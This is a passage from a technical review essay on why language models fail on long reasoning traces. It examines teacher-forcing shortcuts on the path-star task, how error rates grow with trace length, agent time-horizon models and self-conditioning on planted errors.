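| 4 8 | 2 | Find the connection that starts with 8 |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | Find the connection that starts with 2 |

The rule for the last two rows is a single lookup, and the model learns it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Here the cue is the correct previous node. Once the model has learned the lookup, only the first node, not the second or third, still provides a training signal for learning to trace a path backwards.

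That one node may not be enough to learn from. To predict the 8, the model has to combine three lookups, and if any of them is wrong, the result is usually a random node. A partly correct method scores no better than a guess, so the loss doesn't guide training towards the full solution. If there were 10 candidate rules for each lookup, the model would have to search 1,000 combinations for this graph and a billion for arms with nine connections.

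So the model guesses among 8, 5 and 9, choosing each a third of the time, and follows the chosen arm to its end. A typical wrong answer is 4 9 1 3. The training loss hardly reflects the problem. Guessing among three arms gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, on the first node and zero on the other two, an average of 0.37 per node. With arms of 100 nodes, the average would be 0.01, although the model would still fail two thirds of the time.

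In the experiments, models trained on 200,000 graphs fitted the training data perfectly but solved new graphs of the same size only about as often as if they had picked an arm at random. This was true of small and large transformers and of Mamba, which has a different architecture. When given a random first node, the models followed its arm correctly in nearly every case, which confirms that they had learned the lookup.

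Two changes to the training helped. In the first, the model wrote the path backwards, as 7 2 8 4, so it could find each node with a single lookup. Even models trained from scratch then solved the task. The second change replaced the correct answer so far with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked only on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned to predict the nodes in order from last to first.

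### A fault of teacher forcing without exposure bias

Teacher forcing causes this failure, because the model learns to look up the next node only from the correct previous one. The failure isn't exposure bias, though, because the model makes its mistake on the first node it has to choose, when the prefix contains only the question and the correct start. After a wrong choice, it continues its own text without difficulty, since following 4 9 with 1 3 takes the same lookup as following 4 8 with 2 7.

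In 2024, Frydenlund separated exposure bias from the failure to learn a plan by supplying the correct prefix at every position during testing as well as training, which removes the mismatch between the two. The models still predicted the first node no better than chance and every later node perfectly.

Practising on its own answers also wouldn't teach the model a choice it hadn't learned. A reward for reaching the target depends only on the first node, so it gives the model the same single clue as before. In *PITA* (2025), a model that had learned the shortcut ended with zero accuracy on star graphs after direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from better and worse answers.

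### The dispute over the task

Later work has confirmed the failure but questioned its cause. Frydenlund trained models to predict only the first node, which leaves no shortcut to learn, and they still failed. The shortcut therefore doesn't directly prevent learning. At most, it uses up the training signal from the later nodes, which is now Bachmann and Nagarajan's position.

The order of the connections mattered a great deal. When Frydenlund shuffled whole arms but kept the connections within each arm in sequence, and put the question before the graph, ordinary models learned the task in every run. This version is easier partly because the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of places. Even so, the result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from piecing together an arm from scattered connections.

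Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several ways for standard autoregressive models to learn the task with shuffled connections, most of them with ordinary teacher forcing. Two of these were training on arms of different lengths and asking for a path to a node partway along an arm. Both give the model easier versions of the problem, so it can learn to go back one connection, then two, then three. The shortcut is still available in these versions, so it can't fully explain why the task is hard to learn.

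Replacing some nodes in the answer so far with random ones also helped. This closely resembles scheduled sampling, but here it works for a reason unrelated to exposure bias. When the previous node is missing or unreliable, the model has to look further back, so it learns to combine several lookups. A model can therefore benefit from noisy prefixes even if it did not suffer from exposure bias.

Frydenlund concludes that we can learn little about next-token training in general from the task, and that the hard part isn't planning. In one test, the models had to match the first node of each arm with its last, going through the arms in sorted order. This requires no choice between arms, yet the models learned to do it in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund also tried graphs with 2 to 5 arms of 5 to 15 nodes, and every method, including the successful ones, did worse as the graphs grew.

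Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that the original version, which uses a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, is harder than versions that generate new graphs throughout training. When Frydenlund returned to the original settings, asking for nodes partway along an arm worked in only 3 of 20 runs, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a method can't work.

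*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) takes a middle position. It confirms that models trained on next-token prediction fail on the star graph and that models trained to predict several tokens at once succeed. It then introduces a binary-tree task in which the previous node no longer reveals the next. Models trained on next-token prediction begin to learn this task, so the shortcut matters, but models trained to predict several tokens still do better.

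In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one huge graph for all examples, so that the model could memorise its connections instead of reading them each time. They trained the model on paths to three quarters of the end points and tested it on the rest. Next-token training now succeeded, and the model predicted the first node with up to 100% accuracy in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. This worked even when the model trained on only the first node of each path.

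The argument about combining lookups implies that this should have been nearly impossible. The model seems to succeed because it stores nodes from the same arm close together in its internal representation, so it can find the first node by checking which one is nearest to the target. The team still reproduced the failure on new graphs. The first step is therefore most likely to go unlearned when a problem contains unfamiliar facts that the model has to connect while solving it.

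### Plans in written reasoning

Long mathematical problems often have this character, but a chain of thought makes them easier. A model that can write "7 comes after 2, 2 comes after 8, 8 comes after 4" before it answers doesn't have to combine the lookups internally. The risk is greatest when the training text leaves out the search. A published proof may open with a well-chosen substitution but omit how the author found it. Teacher forcing on such proofs could teach a model to carry out each step without teaching it how to find the opening one. DeepSeek-R1's traces include more of the search than these proofs do.

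Letting a model write before it answers isn't enough by itself. Frydenlund let models list the nodes of the right arm in any order before giving the path. Starting from the target would have made this trivial, but the models didn't learn to do so without training on that order.

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts part of the plan into the training text. In some examples, a later node is inserted between two markers just after the start, so the path 4 8 2 7 becomes 4, then a marked 2, then 8 2 7. Training is otherwise ordinary teacher forcing. On graphs with 20 short arms, accuracy rose from 5% to 100%, even when the model wrote no marked node in its answer. On graphs with two longer arms, accuracy stayed near 50% without a marked node but reached 91% when the model first wrote part of the route as a goal. The paper treats exposure bias as a consequence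 of the unlearned node, since a wrong first choice leaves the model with a prefix it never saw in training.

Unlearned plans can explain the failure of long traces only if longer problems contain more choices of this kind. In the path-star task, the model's accuracy depends on the number of arms, and a longer arm adds no further chances to go wrong once the model has chosen. But if a proof required ten choices and the model guessed between two options each time, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The success rate would then fall exponentially with the number of choices, as in LeCun's formula, and the errors would be concentrated at those choices. No one has counted how many such choices real reasoning traces contain. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that their result extends to richer tasks, such as writing stories.

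## Whether the error rate rises as a trace gets longer

If exposure bias makes long traces fail, the per-step error rate should rise along a trace, because the share of traces that already contain a mistake grows with every step. The other explanations predict different curves. They differ most clearly when the steps that follow only correct steps are counted separately:

| Explanation | Error rate over all traces | Error rate when all earlier steps are correct |
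|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias | Rises | Flat, unless correct text in an unfamiliar style also causes errors |
| Small constant error rate | Flat | Flat |
| No amplification in ordinary training | Flat, unless later steps are harder | Flat, unless later steps are harder |
| Long contexts | Rises | Rises |
| Unlearned plans | High at a few choices, low elsewhere | High at a few choices, low elsewhere |

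Many studies grade only whole answers. These studies test whether the error rate rises on correct prefixes, because the first error always follows a correct prefix. If that rate is constant, doubling the length of an answer squares the chance that it is flawless. If the share of flawless answers falls faster than that, the error rate on correct prefixes must be rising.

### Hard problems have longer traces

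The simplest approach is to collect a model's traces and plot accuracy against length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) did this for 500 mathematics problems, sorting each model's traces into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third- and fourth-shortest groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. The accuracy of a small model distilled from R1 fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its peak.

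These figures are weak evidence about the effect of length, because the groups contain different problems. Hard problems need longer traces and also cause more errors. Suppose easy problems take 10 steps with an error rate of 0.5% per step, and hard problems take 100 steps with a rate of 2%. A model that never recovers from an error will fail on 5% of the easy problems and 87% of the hard ones, even though its error rate stays constant within each trace.

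Researchers have avoided this mistake by making a task longer without making its steps harder, by comparing several traces for the same problem, and by checking each step to find where the first error occurs.

### Easy tasks made longer

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat one simple operation. The easiest task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The others were adding two long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The researchers usually used 100 problems at each length and counted an answer as right only if every position was right.

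A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed. To describe this, the researchers let the error rate grow with the length $N$:

$$P(\text{flawless}) = \exp\left(-\beta_0\,N\,\alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the error rate in very short answers and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the rate grows with each added position. The fitted values of $\alpha$ ran from 1.003 to 1.10, and a value of 1 would mean a constant rate. Even a small excess over 1 changes the curve a great deal. If $\alpha$ is 1.02 and accuracy is 50% at 80 positions, the two curves compare as follows:

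| Positions | Constant error rate | Error rate growing by 2% per position |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71% | 85% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 120 | 35% | 10% |
| 160 | 25% | 0.1% |

The length at which accuracy fell to 50% varied from 7 to 344 positions. Several other formulas fitted about as well, so the data show that accuracy falls steeply but don't determine the exact shape of the curve. As with GPT-4o's sorting puzzles, a mixture of easy and hard problems can't explain a fall this steep.

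Hou and colleagues infer that errors at earlier steps raise the error rate at later ones. But they counted only flawless answers, so what a model did after its first mistake in an answer could not affect that answer's score. Mistakes made before an answer began could still have affected it. The models answered ten problems in one reply, so wrong answers to the first few may have been in the context when they reached the rest. The reasoning models could also have made mistakes in a hidden trace before they answered.

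Splitting the task into pieces helped, which is further evidence against a constant error rate. If every position had the same chance of error, a model would do equally well with 80 positions at once or in two sets of 40. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the symbol strings in two pieces, its 50% point rose from about 80 positions to 136, and with three pieces to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of this benefit because it made mistakes when joining the pieces.

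*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) instead found that a constant error rate best fit 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, across 10,664 runs. In the other eight, accuracy stayed steady up to some length and then dropped. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* compared only three shapes for the decline in accuracy (a constant rate, a threshold and a straight line), so a slowly rising rate might still have matched the constant-rate curve best. Variation in difficulty could also have hidden a rise by making the decline more gradual.

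Longer tasks usually come with longer prompts, so it is hard to tell whether the extra steps or the extra text lowers accuracy. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models which of four assignments made a logical formula true. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 100% with 4 levels of nesting to 35% with 12, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the more deeply nested formulas were longer to read and also took more steps to evaluate, so this result doesn't separate the two effects.

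Another of their tests added text without adding necessary steps. The word problems included statements about people irrelevant to the question. With four such people, DeepSeek-R1 solved 65% of the problems within five attempts. After the researchers added 60 irrelevant sentences, it solved 25%. Each figure comes from only 20 problems, but R1 also did worse with the extra sentences when there were one, two or six irrelevant people.

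### Depth and trace length

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a random list of equalities, such as $a_1 = a_5$ and $a_5 = a_9$, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. The depth of a question is the number of equalities in the shortest chain between the two variables. With 144 variables, DeepSeek-R1's error rate was about 0.04% at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. If the risk per equality had been the same at both depths, the error rate at depth 7 would have been about 0.09%.

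Depth in this task does not measure trace length. The study doesn't report how long the traces were, and a model looking for a chain of seven links may have to follow many false leads. If each variable leads to about two new ones, the number of variables to check doubles with every link, which makes it 16 times larger at depth 7 than at depth 3. The error rate was about 20 times higher, so a constant error rate per variable checked could explain most of the rise. The error rate at depth 3 is also uncertain, because 0.04% is only one wrong answer in 2,500.

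In the same study, R1 made more errors when it answered ten questions about one list in a single context than when each question had its own context. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to diluted attention, but R1's earlier answers were also in the context and could also have contributed. Newer models did better overall. With 144 variables, the highest error rate across all densities of equalities was about 3.4% for R1 and about 1% for both GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

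### The same steps in a longer task

The most direct test gives a model identical steps in a short task and a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, built such a task from a starting digit $x_0$ and two lists of numbers. At each step the model computes

$$x_k = a_k\,x_{k-1} + b_k$$

and every result is a single digit. The 24-step version is exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 values right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

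This drop of 15.5 percentage points was replicated on new sets of problems, where the same model lost 9.5 to 14 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost 31.5 points on its first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

Zhao also recorded where each answer first went wrong. In one experiment, after 18 correct steps, Qwen3-8B had a 1.8% chance of making an error in steps 19 to 24 if the task ended at step 24, and a 13.4% chance if it continued to step 48. The steps were the same and the earlier values in the answer were correct, so neither harder steps nor an earlier wrong value can explain the difference. However, the scoring did not cover the reasoning before the answer, which may have contained mistakes that the model corrected.

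To find the cause, Zhao varied parts of the prompt separately. Giving the model lists of 48 numbers but asking for only 24 values lowered the score by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values lowered it by another 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The longer lists added just 144 tokens to the prompt, although the model also wrote 1.42 times as much in response. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more values accounted for just over a third.

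These results favour the long-context explanation, and it is surprising that 144 extra tokens were enough. They don't show whether the model had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or was affected by its own longer trace.

The error rate also rose within single runs of the long task. If the rate were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. Qwen3-8B was 50 to 63 percentage points below that level, and gpt-oss-20b was 13 points below it on the corresponding test with 96 steps.

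The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao supplied the correct 24th value and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, Qwen3-8B made about as few errors as on the first 24 steps. But the new task left out both the model's reasoning about the earlier steps and half of each list, so either could have caused the rise in the error rate. Accuracy also falls from turn to turn in a running-sum task that Sinha and colleagues used to separate the effect of length from the effect of the model's own errors.

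### Short and long traces for the same problem

Open-ended mathematics problems can't be lengthened so neatly, but a model can attempt the same problem many times. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 traces per question from four reasoning models and compared the shortest with the longest. The table gives averages over three mathematics competitions. The last column is the accuracy the longest traces would have if the risk per token were constant and equal to that in the shortest traces.

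| Model | Shortest trace | Longest trace | Longest, at a constant risk per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083 tokens) | 28.9% (19,098 tokens) | 29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791 tokens) | 37.8% (19,233 tokens) | 18% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109 tokens) | 56.7% (21,867 tokens) | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% (12,750 tokens) | 58.9% (24,615 tokens) | 70% |

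The longest traces were much less accurate in every model, but only R1-0528's accuracy on them was clearly lower than a constant risk of error would predict. The prediction is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard. Allowing for differences in difficulty would raise the expected accuracy of the longest traces, so these averages could hide a modest rise in risk.

The comparison also doesn't establish that length causes errors. A mistake may instead make the trace longer, if it leads to a contradiction and the model generates further attempts. Hassid and colleagues excluded traces that reached the 32,768-token limit before the reasoning was complete, many of which were stuck in endless loops.

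Very short traces can also be inaccurate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) placed the traces for each competition problem on a scale from shortest to longest. For R1 and two other families of reasoning models, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found the same pattern among answers to the same question.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain the inverted U as a trade-off. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier but gives the model more chances to fail. If a problem takes $N$ steps, their formula for accuracy is

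$$A(N) = \alpha\,\big[(1-\sigma)\,(1-E(N))\big]^N$$

where $\sigma$ is the chance of choosing the wrong next sub-problem, $E(N)$ is the chance of getting a sub-problem wrong, and $\alpha$ is a constant (unrelated to the growth factor above). $E(N)$ falls as the steps get smaller, which helps most at first. Beyond some length, the extra chances to fail outweigh the gain. The formula assumes that the chance of solving a sub-problem doesn't depend on earlier steps, so an inverted U can appear without any exposure bias.

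Their experiments with small models suggest that something else is also happening. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model on sums with 24 additions, using solutions that did between one and about five additions per step. The step size stayed the same throughout a solution, so a mistake could not make the solution longer. If any error ruins the answer, the accuracies imply these error rates:

| Steps used for the same kind of sum | Accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
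|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 68% | 1.6% |

The error rate per step was twice as high in the longest solutions as in the shortest, even though a single addition is easier than five. The formula predicts a falling rate in this case. The model was small and trained on one narrow task, but the result agrees with Zhao's finding that a step can become less reliable in a longer sequence.

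The best length also depends on the model. Wu and colleagues generated 60 solutions to each of several hard mathematics questions, using Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training. The best length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found a similar pattern under reinforcement learning, where more capable models settled on shorter traces and harder tasks led to longer ones. The length at which accuracy starts to fall is therefore not a fixed limit on how long a model can reason.

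### The half-life of an AI agent

Research on agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor, covers much longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, rated each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

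$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

This is LeCun's formula with task length measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in tokens, and the horizon is a half-life. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow, because an agent that repaired a fixed share of its mistakes would also fail at a constant rate.

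The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's paper found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. A Weibull curve can describe this difference with one more parameter, $k$:

$$S(t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k}\right]$$

The parameter $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls during the task if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. METR's ratios correspond to a $k$ of about 0.6 to 0.8. Ord withdrew the constant-rate assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after later fits put $k$ significantly below 1 for every model. Most models had a $k$ near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

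Taken literally, this means that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, the opposite of what exposure bias predicts. But the difficulty trap applies here too, because METR's long tasks are not longer versions of its short ones. Suppose agents have a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. They succeed on 75% of 10-minute tasks. With a single constant failure rate, they would succeed on only 5% of 100-minute tasks, but with this mixture they succeed on 47%, because they still complete most of the easier ones. The overall failure rate seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

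Zhao proved that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the error rate rises as a trace gets longer. If a Weibull curve fits the overall data with a $k$ of 0.6, the value within individual tasks could be 0.6 or anything higher, including values above 1, for which the failure rate rises.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. Let $Z$ be the difficulty of a task, so that one attempt succeeds with probability $\exp[-Z(t/s)^k]$. If attempts are independent, two of them both succeed with probability

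$$\exp\left[-2Z\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k}\right] = \exp\left[-Z\left(\frac{2^{1/k}\,t}{s}\right)^{k}\right]$$

Two successes at length $t$ are therefore as likely as one success at length $2^{1/k}t$, which is twice as long if the failure rate is constant but only 1.4 times as long if $k = 2$. Comparing the two success curves gives an estimate of $k$ even when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

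In the newer release of METR's data, this method gave a typical $k$ of about 1.5, and nine of the ten most capable models had a $k$ reliably above 1, which would mean a rising failure rate. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten had a $k$ reliably above 1. The method also assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task, and that assumption failed in Zhao's experiment. METR's data therefore don't establish whether the failure rate rises or falls as an agent works.

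### What a day-long horizon would require

A horizon sets a limit on fatal errors, which are errors the agent never repairs. Ord reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best 50% horizon in METR's original data from March 2025, at 59 minutes. Horizons in that data doubled about every seven months, so the table also shows what a 24-hour horizon would require.

The number of steps an agent takes per minute of human work is unknown, so the table uses two possible values. The last column is based on the assumption that 1% of steps go wrong.

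| 50% horizon | Steps per human minute | Fatal errors, at most | Share of mistakes the agent must repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 minutes | 1 | 1 in 85 steps | None |
| 59 minutes | 10 | 1 in 850 steps | 88% |
| 24 hours | 1 | 1 in 2,100 steps | 95% |
| 24 hours | 10 | 1 in 21,000 steps | 99.5% |

An agent could meet these limits by making very few mistakes, by repairing nearly all of them, or by some combination, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone. In a pessimistic version of LeCun's argument, 1% of steps go wrong and the agent repairs none of them. At one step per minute, this version is compatible with the 59-minute horizon but would be incompatible with a 24-hour one.

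An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so it is reliable only on much shorter tasks. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 24-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 21 minutes at 99%. With a $k$ of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. Ord considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain because curves that fit the existing data about equally well can differ by a factor of 20 at that level.

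A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, repeated attempts at a task in METR's data all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Much of an agent's failure rate therefore comes from tasks that it almost never completes. On long tasks that it almost always completes, its fatal errors must be even rarer than the table suggests.

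## Whether a model's own mistakes cause further mistakes

Errors in long outputs tend to cluster, but clustering alone doesn't show that one error causes the next. Guo and colleagues found an error rate of 8.9% after an error and 3.1% after a correct step, a gap that a mixture of easy and hard puzzles could produce. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% per step on four fifths of the puzzles and 12% on the rest, and no step affects any other. Most errors then come from the hard puzzles, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong. Over all the puzzles, the error rate is about 9% after an error and 3% after a correct step.

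To test whether a model's mistakes cause further mistakes, researchers have to change the text the model has already written while keeping the problem the same. They also have to distinguish new mistakes from those carried over from earlier steps.

### Snowballing hallucinations

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that one mistake can lead a model to make another, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", were often wrong, and then gave a false reason. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false reasons in this way and ChatGPT rejected 67%, so ignorance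 does not explain most of them.

The first answer did cause the false reason, but all the numbers in the test were prime, so a model that began with "No" could only retract it or invent a factor. An early mistake in a calculation is less restrictive, because a model that has written "23 − 20 = 4" can still add 6 correctly. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Even then, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

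Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this by correcting the first wrong fact in a model's answer and having the model continue from there. They collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions from three models, including one reasoning model. In each answer, the model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. With the correction, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

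Replacing the mistake with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as replacing it with the correct fact, which weakens the apparent evidence of snowballing. Among the 97 answers where the model continued after both replacements, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. If false text made models less accurate, the correct fact should have led to fewer later errors than the wrong one.

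The way the researchers chose the answers may explain much of the fall. They selected answers in which the model had elaborated on its mistake, so almost any fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors. The models also answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked directly, so the snowballing that Zhang's group described, where a model gets wrong something it can otherwise answer correctly, could hardly occur.

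In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how unsupported claims cluster in longer factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in larger models.

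The ratio is a poor measure of this, because the smallest model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time even after a supported one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The gap in percentage points also grew, from about 6 to about 21. But larger models are accurate on some topics and inaccurate on others, which would produce more clustering even if no claim affected the next. Chakrabarti tried to control for this by using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but such answers can still differ widely in difficulty.

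Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the weaker one's choice of tokens after a false claim, which removed 35 to 74% of the later unsupported claims. The adjustment kept the average gap between the two models' predictions fixed, but it still used the stronger model's predictions for each token and left the earlier false claim in place. The result therefore shows that later errors can be prevented, but it doesn't show that the earlier claim caused them.

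### A running sum with planted errors

In the clearest experiment on this question, Sinha and colleagues gave models a very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, and the user names them in that order, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

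The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, this would mean an error on about 4.5% of turns.

The first turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. But models stayed close to perfect over many turns when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers, so neither operation on its own explains the errors. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers the user supplied, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

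Self-conditioning, in which errors in the context lead to more errors, can't explain why half the runs had failed by turn 15, because no errors come before the first mistake in a run. It could, however, affect turn accuracy, the share of turns on which the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on.

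To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha's group rewrote the model's earlier replies in the same format, but made a chosen share of the totals wrong, from none to all. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If none of the totals are wrong, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the longer context. Any further drop as the share of wrong totals rises must come from the errors, because the context length and the task stay the same.

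Both effects appeared. With a clean history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and larger models lost less accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but all three became less accurate as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Larger size therefore solved the long-context problem for this task, at least up to 100 turns, but did not remove self-conditioning.

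This is good evidence that errors in the context cause new errors. It meets the second condition for exposure bias better than any study of unedited text, but the planted totals were artificial, so they may differ from the mistakes a model would make itself. A history in which half the answers are wrong is also far from what a capable model normally produces.

How much self-conditioning matters in practice depends on its strength at low error rates. Let $e_0$ be the error rate after a clean history, and suppose that each additional percentage point of errors in the history raises the rate by $k$ points. The share of errors $f$ then settles where

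$$f = e_0 + kf, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{e_0}{1-k}$$

With $e_0$ = 1%, a $k$ of 0.3 raises the long-run error rate only to 1.4%, while a $k$ of 0.9 raises it to 10%. So a model could show clear self-conditioning in an experiment with heavily corrupted histories but make few additional errors because of it in ordinary use.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of failed AI agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks resembled self-conditioning, because the agents kept repeating earlier mistakes. These are rough estimates based on other researchers' notes. An agent might also repeat a mistake because it was never able to produce an alternative.

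### One false count

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) planted a single error instead of many. Each run used a ledger of up to 400 records, each with a code and two numbers. For every record, Qwen3-8B had to write how many records it had processed, copy the code and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. It answered without a chain of thought, and its replies stayed in the context.

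The model never miscounted in 20 runs of 400 steps when its replies were left unedited. At around step 100, Serval raised the count in the model's latest reply by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still exactly 10 too high. When every later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

This is inheritance without error amplification, because the model kept adding 1 correctly after about a hundred true entries and one false one. Adding 1 is very easy, though, and a single error might do more harm in the harder running-sum task.

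The counter was more vulnerable to irrelevant text. When Serval inserted a block of it before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, although there were no earlier counting errors to build on. In a second experiment with 200 steps, the irrelevant text caused miscounting in 15 of 20 runs. No runs miscounted when a reminder of the true count followed each block of text, but 19 runs failed when neutral filler of the same length replaced the reminder.

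The model's error rate in spotting duplicates also rose, from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. To check whether earlier mistakes were responsible, Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and runs on a second machine gave a similar result. The rise therefore doesn't seem to require earlier errors, although eight errors are too few for a firm conclusion. The later steps were also harder, because they included repeats of codes from much further back.

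### Models that reason before they answer

Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-sum experiment with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long trace before each reply. Self-conditioning disappeared, with accuracy at turn 100 staying about the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier reply was wrong.

They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the cause may be that the software deletes each reasoning trace once the model has replied, so at the next turn the model has only its earlier totals and starts reasoning from scratch. The second explanation would not require the model to respond differently to its own mistakes.

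In the same study, Gemma3 models that wrote a chain of thought without this kind of training still self-conditioned. But their flawed reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the context, whereas the Qwen3 thinking models had theirs deleted, so either the training or the deletion could explain the difference. The researchers couldn't separate the two by deleting the Gemma models' earlier reasoning, because the models then stopped writing any. Gemma3-12B without reasoning did better when the researchers removed all but the most recent turns, which supports the deletion explanation, but the shorter context could also have helped.

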